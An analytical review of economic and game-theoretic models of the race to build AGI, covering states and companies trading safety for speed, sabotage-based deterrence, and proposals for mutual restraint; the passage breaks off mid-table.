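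The rivals may also want different things. A report by CNAS (2026), an American think tank, leaves open how far China is pursuing AGI. If Beijing mainly wants useful AI systems that are less capable than AGI, *A* − *B* is small for China and it has little reason to take risks to be first.

A government may also ignore *c* entirely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so both countries cut it to the minimum. The paper attributes this to rivalry, but a country that valued only its own capability would make the same choice, because the formula leaves out the damage from an AI disaster. The result applies to governments that ignore the danger, so we can infer little from it about governments that weigh the danger against the prize.

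### Why repetition helps less than usual

Governments make this choice repeatedly. They revise budgets and rules every year and can respond to what their rivals do. In most games, repetition makes cooperation easier. If two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, and care enough about the future, each can deter the other from defecting by threatening to retaliate. If they know which round is last, the threat no longer works. Both will defect in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

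The usual argument for cooperation assumes that a country that cheats can be punished in a later round. Nobody knows when the last round of the AGI race will be, which should encourage cooperation. But a country that breaks an agreement might win the race in that same round, before its rival can retaliate.

Abraham and colleagues put this into a repeated version of their model. In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − *p*. If it doesn't, the countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they have and play again. Call these returns *R* for each country if both hold back, *P* if both accelerate, and *T* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to one programme until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

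((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *R* − *T*

In the example with *c* = 10, the expression in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, *R* must exceed *T* by about 0.67. If the chance is 50 percent, *R* must exceed *T* by 6. Either way, a country has to earn more from shared caution than from rushing ahead alone, even before AGI arrives. This is a demanding condition, though it could hold if rushed products caused accidents and drove customers away.

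Retaliation makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate until AGI arrives. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Restraint then lasts if

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*T* − *P*)

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the agreement. The country makes the shared cost *c* unavoidable and gives up the ordinary returns from restraint. The right side is what the country gains before its rival responds: a chance of building AGI while it has the better odds, plus one round of extra returns.

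If the ordinary returns are all equal, the condition in the example becomes 10 > 16(1 − *p*). Restraint can therefore last if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 percent. The same numbers gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once, so the threat to race forever can sustain restraint where a one-time choice would lead both to race.

A round is best understood as the time it takes to discover a breach and respond. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month. If a rival takes a month to notice cheating, the expected gain from cheating is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. If the rival takes a year, the chance that AGI arrives first is 46 percent and the expected gain is 7.4. An agreement therefore depends heavily on countries' ability to check on each other, and it becomes more fragile as AGI gets closer. Countries that expect the agreement to collapse near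 the end also have less reason to keep it now, since they will probably incur *c* anyway.

Abraham and colleagues hold *p* constant over time and whether or not countries accelerate, although they acknowledge that it could change as technology advances. In their model, racing therefore affects who builds AGI but not when. If accelerating made AGI arrive sooner, a country that cheated would be more likely to finish before anyone could respond.

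Ordinary profits could cause more trouble for the agreement. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of returns before it arrives. The agreement in the example would fail if both countries earned one unit more per round by accelerating than by holding back. A long race favours cooperation only if restraint pays reasonably well in the meantime, but AI companies currently make money by releasing better models quickly.

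The threat to retaliate also depends on governments controlling their AI industries, as Abraham and colleagues assume they do. If an American company secretly sped up, China might think the United States had broken the agreement and start racing permanently, even though Washington had kept its word. Roussel and colleagues add that a ruling party is also competing to win the next election, which can lead it to make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

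A more basic objection is that AI may have no finish line, and so no single round in which someone wins. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields much sooner than others. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and Lawfare argues that a temporary lead brings little reward. If they are right, a country that broke an agreement would still have to deal with its rival afterwards, so the usual argument for cooperation in repeated games would apply again. The main reason to doubt this is the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

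### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that two countries could each deploy an AGI they expect to do them more harm than good, because each fears the other will deploy first. They would still deploy if the possible catastrophe were worse.

In Tan's model, an AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each country *D*. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share *S* of the benefits. Their expected payoffs are

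Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The country prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But deploying is worth the risk in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* to be greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

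With *I* = 10, *D* = 200, π = 0.8 and *S* = 0, the suicide region covers AGI values from 12.5 to 62.5. If AGI is worth 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each would rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the disaster did twice as much damage, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 112.5.

This result depends heavily on what a country thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following, which assumes that the rival will deploy if the country doesn't. Similarly, in the model of Abraham and colleagues, *c* makes no difference once the rival has accelerated. A country that trusted its rival to wait would expect to lose 18 by going ahead and nothing by waiting, so it would wait too. Tan explains the difference by saying that the earlier model describes a choice before the race begins, whereas in this one the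 race is already under way.

Tan's assumption has a better defence. If the value of AGI keeps rising, it will eventually pass 62.5, and one country will then want to deploy. A country that expects this would rather deploy slightly earlier than become the follower. Its rival can anticipate this and deploy earlier still, until both are ready to deploy at 12.5. Knowing this, the two countries would find it hard to trust each other to wait without an agreement that both can enforce. But this argument also holds π fixed when comparing leading with following. Tan assumes elsewhere that safety improves with research time, in which case a mutual delay would make the eventual deployment less dangerous for both.

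The assumption that the follower gets nothing is just as important. If the follower in the example received about 44 percent of the benefits, neither country would deploy until deployment was good for the two combined. Tan therefore recommends a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits of AGI. A country that expects to keep its independence and adopt AGI soon after the winner already has some protection against getting nothing.

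Tan also assumes at first that both countries are equally careful. If a country thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, it has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals *D* multiplied by the difference in safety. If a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, the premium is 200 × 0.1 = 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would rather deploy an AGI with no economic value than let its rival go first. A country that thinks its rival is more careful has less reason to go first, though few governments are likely to think that.

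The two models also differ on what would happen after a serious but survivable AI accident. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, an accident that convinced both governments that *c* was 25 rather than 10 would make restraint stable. Tan predicts that such an accident would not slow the race, and might speed it up if each side blamed the other's carelessness. The outcome probably depends on whether the accident happens while each government still believes that the other could stop.

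Tan's other remedy is to require the leader to put up a large deposit before deployment, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. For the leader to take full account of the harm to both countries, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, twice the cost of the disaster to one of them. Tan admits that nobody could pay this when *D* is the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help. That may work for companies, but no authority stands above the United States and China to collect the money.

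*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's payoffs to any number of competitors and warns that cooperation between rivals increases the expected damage if it speeds up AGI development, unless they have to pay a fee that reflects that damage.

### Sabotage as a third choice

A country that fears losing can also slow its rival down. In the example with *c* = 10, each country expects 50 when both accelerate. Suppose either can spend 6 on sabotage that raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth 16, so each country gains from sabotage whatever the other does. If both do it, the odds are even again and each expects only 44.

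Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar trap in a model of the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Like Abraham and colleagues, Root leaves out the companies and treats each country as a single player.

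Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the impulse that drives states to race can also keep the peace. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage, ranging from covert disruption to the destruction of data centres, would deter any state from aggressively pursuing dominance in AI.

The example suggests that the threat of sabotage deters a country from racing only if an attack would leave it worse off than if it had held back. Suppose sabotage stops a rushed programme completely and returns both countries to the baseline. A country that accelerates and gets caught receives 60, the same as if it had held back. If it escapes, it receives 66, so it should still try, however good its rival is at sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made this objection without numbers, arguing that a state loses about as much by halting a programme as by losing it to an attack.

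The country making the threat also has to be willing to carry it out. It can expect 50 if it responds by racing, or 60 minus the harm from any retaliation if it responds with sabotage. It will choose sabotage only if it expects that harm to be less than 10, the shared danger *c* that sabotage removes. The attack therefore has to hurt the racer without provoking that much retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think states can manage this. Frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, its supply chains are fragile, and most companies have poor security, so a state can do a lot of damage before it needs to use missiles. They reply to Rehman that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project and reveal the state's intentions.

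Mazarr doubts the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if companies learn to protect themselves against hacking and covert sabotage, states will have only ballistic attacks left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents for states sabotaging technology they fear. For example, the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States launched cyberattacks on North Korea's and, with Israel's help, on Iran's. But the first case took place during a world war, and the other two were attacks by a superpower on much weaker countries, one of which, North Korea, still got the bomb. These cases provide little evidence about what would happen if two nuclear powers sabotaged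 each other. The same paper says that stability in that situation would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to damage it.

The hardest part may be seeing what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easier to count than new algorithms, and that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. A state could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud computing service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Spying more closely could make things worse, because the agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

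Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal, in its present form, does not meet the standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their red line is fully autonomous AI research, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a country knows when someone has shut down its power grid, while it may not know when a rival's researchers have handed over the last of their work to AI, especially since AI already does a growing share of it.

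Their strongest reply is that these dangers do not come from MAIM. States will be tempted to sabotage a rival that is close to superintelligence whether or not anyone has a doctrine for it, so it is better to discuss red lines and inspections in advance. This is a good argument for talking, but a less persuasive one for threats, which could make a nervous government more likely to strike first. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. In the model, however, speed would help only if it didn't also raise *c*.

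Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks harder by dispersing, hiding and protecting their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. In response to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, Mazarr argues that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

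*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however AGI develops, instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that can withstand coming second has a higher *B*, and so less reason to race. It can start preparing without anyone's permission. But each country decides whether to race based on its own *A* and *B*, so American preparations would do little to reassure China, which would have to prepare too.

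## How much safety would competitors give up to win?

Most of the models so far gave each country two options, such as racing or holding back, but real developers can choose how cautious to be. A company can test a new system for a week or a year, and restrict it heavily or lightly. Each precaution makes a disaster less likely but uses time and money that could have made the system more capable. Several economists and political scientists have tried to work out how much safety competitors would give up to win.

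### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *k*, drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *k* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends before they finish.

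Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, and µ determines how much that helps the team win. If µ is 10, differences in ability usually still decide the race, but if µ is 0.1, the least careful team almost always wins.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*, as a fraction of the difference between winning and disaster, so it doesn't require hostility. If winning is worth 100, coming second 20 and a disaster −100, then *e* is 80/200, or 0.4.

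In an example with µ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 56 percent and its expected payoff to 0.51. The other team has the same reason to cut, and they stop only when both have reached 0.75. If one team then cut another 0.1, its chance of winning would again rise to about 56 percent, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.375 to 0.367. At 0.75, each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 25 percent and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375.

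With *n* teams, the stopping point is

*s* = µ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A small cut of size *d* raises a team's chance of winning by *d*/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains it *dse*/µ. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*. The two are equal at the safety level above.

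More teams make the race more dangerous. In the example, the chance of disaster rises from 25 percent with two teams to 50 percent with three and 70 percent with five. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but cutting safety improves its odds of winning as much as it would in a smaller race. Less enmity makes the race safer. Two teams would choose complete safety if *e* were 0.75 or less, and with *e* at 0.5 the risk with five teams would be 40 percent.

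*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies and gives a useful formula for what each can expect:

expected payoff = average safety × [1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*]

The part in brackets is positive even when *e* is 1. So companies that think losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster would still all benefit from a rule that made each of them more careful.

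### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1.

| µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
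| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows nothing has to consider the cases where it is so far ahead or behind that cutting safety would make no difference. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. But a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes unlikely as µ grows.

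When everyone's capability is known, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, its rival's is 1.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 0.8. The rival could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.4, compared with 0.35 from losing. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.6, the gap in capability divided by *e*. Now the rival would have to go below 0.3 to win, which is no better than losing. The leader wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance would be 80 percent.

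Even in this model, knowing more about rivals sometimes lowers the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56 percent if teams know only their own capability and 42 percent if they know everyone's. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can also lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to have low capability. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

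In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now. Companies publish their models' test scores, and the best public models are often only a few months apart, so the last column of the table is probably the closest match to today's race. Unreleased models still hide some of the gap between companies.

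The highest score always wins in this model, which makes small leads very valuable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 10 and more than 99 percent when *m* is 50.

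If two states know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With *e* = 1, they take no risks when *m* is 2, accept a 50 percent chance of disaster when *m* is 4, and 90 percent when *m* is 20. Roussel and colleagues found something similar with their measure of luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. When states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to win if they are close. As *m* falls, close rivals gain less from cutting safety and quickly become more careful, so the benefit of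 public knowledge comes to outweigh the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found information more dangerous mainly because they studied the extreme case where *m* is infinite.

A race may become more decisive as it goes on. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb would take. The United States then spent heavily to build one in secret. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would become more dangerous as the race nears its end.

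Emery-Xu and colleagues' best example of the dangers of secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that there might have been no race if the Soviets had credibly shown what they had. But the case supports their model only loosely, because the Americans were acting on false as well as incomplete information, and the result was a larger arsenal rather than a less safe technology.

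The work discussed so far does not address whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how quickly a company learns that its rival has stopped, which affects whether it can risk stopping too.

### Laggards who can catch up

In both of these models, capabilities are fixed and each side chooses its safety level once. A real developer can wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds that option. Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which rises by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

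Under these rules, a close race may be safer than an unequal one. In one example, a state has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys at the limit of its knowledge, and a 1 percent chance if it deploys one level below. A laggard at level 1 has no weaker version to use, so it has to take the 11 percent risk or wait. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1 percent.

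The laggard gambles if it badly wants to avoid losing and its technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. If it minds losing less, or has little chance of winning, it waits. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard now has something worth deploying. Armstrong and colleagues found that when capabilities are known, close races are the most dangerous, but in their model the laggard cannot wait, learn and try again later.

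This could matter a great deal for policy towards China. Export controls could make a determined rival more reckless if they kept it slightly behind, but might persuade it to give up if they left it far behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against relying on their model to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap, and suggest reducing enmity may be better. In the model, more enmity sometimes raises the risk of disaster and never lowers it.

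A leader can also offer a laggard something for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Regular payments would work less well, because the laggard would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. Sharing knowledge lets the laggard remain able to make that threat. But if being first is valuable enough, the deal works only when the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

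Letting a rival learn more helps here because the two sides can make a deal, which the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, though, that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### When safety research backfires

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with *e* = 0.3 and one state ahead, they vary the risk of deploying the most powerful version a state can build. Below about 17 percent, both states always deploy that version. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 percent, both can wait until the laggard catches up and then use only the weaker, safer version.

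If researchers reduce the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent, each deployment of the most powerful version becomes safer. But both states start using it when they would otherwise have held back, so the overall chance of disaster goes up. Further reductions help, because both states are already deploying the technology. Safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals would take the risk anyway. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium, which they may not do.

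Armstrong and colleagues' model seems to imply the opposite. If research halves how much each precaution slows a team down, the chance of disaster in the earlier two-team example falls from 25 percent to zero. Halving the slowdown has the same effect in the formula as doubling µ.

But a different research advance produces the opposite result in the same model. Suppose a new training method gives every AI a 20 percent chance of being safe even if its makers take no precautions. Complete safety still requires every precaution, so an AI with safety level *s* now works safely with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*. The two teams respond by cutting *s* from 0.75 to 0.5, because each precaution slows them down as much as before but adds only four-fifths as much safety. The chance of disaster rises from 25 percent to 40 percent. If the new method gave every AI an 80 percent chance of being safe, the teams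 would drop all their precautions, but the risk would still fall to 20 percent.

So safety research helps if it makes caution easier, but may backfire if it mainly makes carelessness less dangerous. The same thing happens in Stafford and colleagues' model, where safety research on the most powerful version reduces how much safety a state gains by using the weaker one.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two ways to make a developer safer. Researchers can find methods that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness. The two are connected, because a competitive developer may respond to better methods by giving up less usefulness.

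### When any competitor could cause the disaster

A team that loses the race may still cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous system before its rival finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this risk makes every team less careful. In the example with two teams, µ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, if the loser's safety level matters as much as the winner's, each team gets only half as much protection from its own precautions. Each therefore cuts its safety from 0.75 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 62.5 percent.

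*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which the most reckless competitor determines the risk for everyone. Each competitor chooses how powerful to make its technology. If the most powerful version crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a disaster. Otherwise they compete for a prize, and a more powerful technology is more likely to win it.

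Polborn finds that all competitors choose equally powerful technology, even if they value the prize very differently. A competitor that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making disaster less likely, because the risk depends only on the most powerful technology. It therefore does better to loosen its restrictions until it matches the most reckless competitor.

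The competitor that values winning most determines how much restraint is possible, because it is the first to gain by breaking any shared limit. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Someone close to that view would put almost no value on winning. In Polborn's model, they would still match a rival who valued winning more, so a safety standard that left out the most reckless competitor would achieve nothing.

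Total recklessness is always an equilibrium, since nobody can make the world safer by being careful alone. But there may be safer equilibria too, and Polborn calculates the safest. Suppose a disaster would be equally bad for two competitors, and the one who values the prize more values it only a tenth as much as avoiding a disaster. If a technology 10 percent more powerful than the rival's wins 57 percent of the time, the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium is about 7 percent. If it wins 95 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 42 percent, because competitors will give up more safety for a slight advantage that almost guarantees victory.

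Polborn also finds that the risk of disaster is highest with two competitors, as long as none of them would gain more from the prize than they would lose in a disaster. With five competitors, the 7 percent risk falls to between 4 and 5 percent, because a small increase in power is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a disaster is just as bad for whoever causes it.

The benefit of extra competitors may be smaller than the paper suggests. In the more decisive case, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 32 percent for five competitors, down from 42 percent for two. But the formula considers only very small increases in power. At a risk of 32 percent, a competitor would still gain by making its technology 5 percent more powerful than the others'. Larger steps like this one stop being worthwhile only when the risk reaches about 38 percent.

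In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually make the race more dangerous, because only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team in a crowded race is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a reckless competitor can bring disaster on itself whether or not it would have won, so more rivals don't protect it.

### Splitting an industry among more developers

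A year later, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Polborn and two co-authors reached a different conclusion about the effect of adding competitors (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). They study companies that divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety reduces the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. They find that when the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

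A much simpler example than theirs shows how this could happen. Suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The chance that its AGI is safe equals the share of its own budget that it spends on safety, and it gets nothing if it loses or causes a disaster. With two equal companies, each spends a third of its budget on speed. With three, each spends 40 percent, and with five, 44 percent. If the industry has 100 units of compute in total, the amount spent on safety falls from 67 units with two companies to 60 with three and 56 with five.

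In this example, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, a company's carelessness matters only if it wins, and each company wins less often when there are more of them. The main difference in Polborn's 2025 model is that a company can also suffer from its own carelessness when it loses. Breaking up a large AI company could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe before anyone has won.

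Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of companies, above which the expected value of achieving AGI is negative rather than positive for the company that achieves it. Companies race anyway. Dziuda explains that a company that stayed out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). This resembles Tan's suicide region, although here the cause is the number of competitors.

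The critical number also determines whether limits on compute make AGI safer. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer. But with few enough companies, some of the extra resources go to safety, and the risk of catastrophe may fall. A limit on compute could then raise that risk. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

A government project can also help, even though it adds a competitor, if it puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private companies to be more careful. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that Switzerland is working on something similar.

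The paper offers a possible reason why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about. A rule that binds every company reduces the pressure on each to give up safety, so a company could want the rule for purely selfish reasons. This doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

### How much does safety cost a developer?

In all of these models, competitors take more risk than they would choose together, and the risk grows when winning matters more or when cutting corners on safety does more to improve the odds of winning. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. The models differ on how much risk competitors take and which policies would reduce it.

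The amount of risk depends on how much safety work slows a developer down, and none of these papers measures that effect. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If customers preferred safer products enough to make up a quarter of that loss, the two teams in the first example would choose complete safety. With five teams, the same preference would reduce the risk only from 70 to 60 percent.

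Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that something like this is already happening, and that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to develop better ways to align those models, or make them do what people intend. This is plausible for failures that customers notice. A company that sells a coding assistant will lose business if the assistant ignores instructions or deletes files.

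But customers may care less about the dangers in these models. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dafoe agrees that competition will reward safety if it is critical to winning. He distinguishes a product's safety for its buyer from the safety of the developer and perhaps the world. A customer choosing between two assistants has little reason to pay more for the one whose maker has better protection against theft or is less likely to lose control of a future model.

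Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may release AI too early when being first brings an advantage, but may also wait so they can learn from rivals' experience. Releasing too early is more likely when companies' technologies are similar, which matters for AGI because the leading developers use many of the same methods.

Even a good estimate of the cost of safety might not predict what companies would do. Redwood Research points out that developers do not necessarily choose precautions by comparing each one's safety benefit with its cost. They may also change their minds during the race. A company whose leaders came to believe that their next model could cause a catastrophe might spend far more on safety than it does now, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once.

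## Can competing companies slow down without being forced to?

AI companies watch each other's releases, and each can speed up or slow down at any time. If each expects its rivals to slow down when it does, they might be able to hold each other to a safe pace without any law requiring it. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several American companies said they wanted something like this.

### Keeping pace with safety

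Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when profit-seeking companies would slow down without being forced to. In their model, two companies each choose a speed between zero and one, where one is racing, and can change it at any time. Safety, meaning the level of AI capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than one. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below that level. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits.

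Fudenberg and Koh model two companies. When one advances at full speed, its profit grows at a rate α and its rival's shrinks at a rate β. They assume α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if they advance together. The companies discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose α is 60 percent a year, β is 40 percent, *r* is 30 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. (These numbers are only illustrative.) If both companies pace, matching the speed of safety, their profits grow by 10 percent a year without risk. Each company's future profits are then worth

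1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 20 percent a year until disaster strikes. When disasters arrive at a constant rate λ, racing is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ)

The two are equal when λ is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.1, which is roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. If the danger is greater, both companies would rather pace together than race together.

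But even if both companies prefer pacing, they may not pace. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for what can last as an equilibrium. The lower one is the same 0.1. Below it, a company can break away and do at least as well as in a joint race, whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing is impossible. Above the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, or 0.3, a company that is ahead would slow down for a while even against a rival that never will. The cutoffs differ because when both companies slow down, each loses some of its own growth but gains from the other's slower progress, so its net loss depends on α − β, while a company that slows down alone loses the full α. In this example, the danger has to be three times as great before a company would slow down alone.

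| Disaster rate per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
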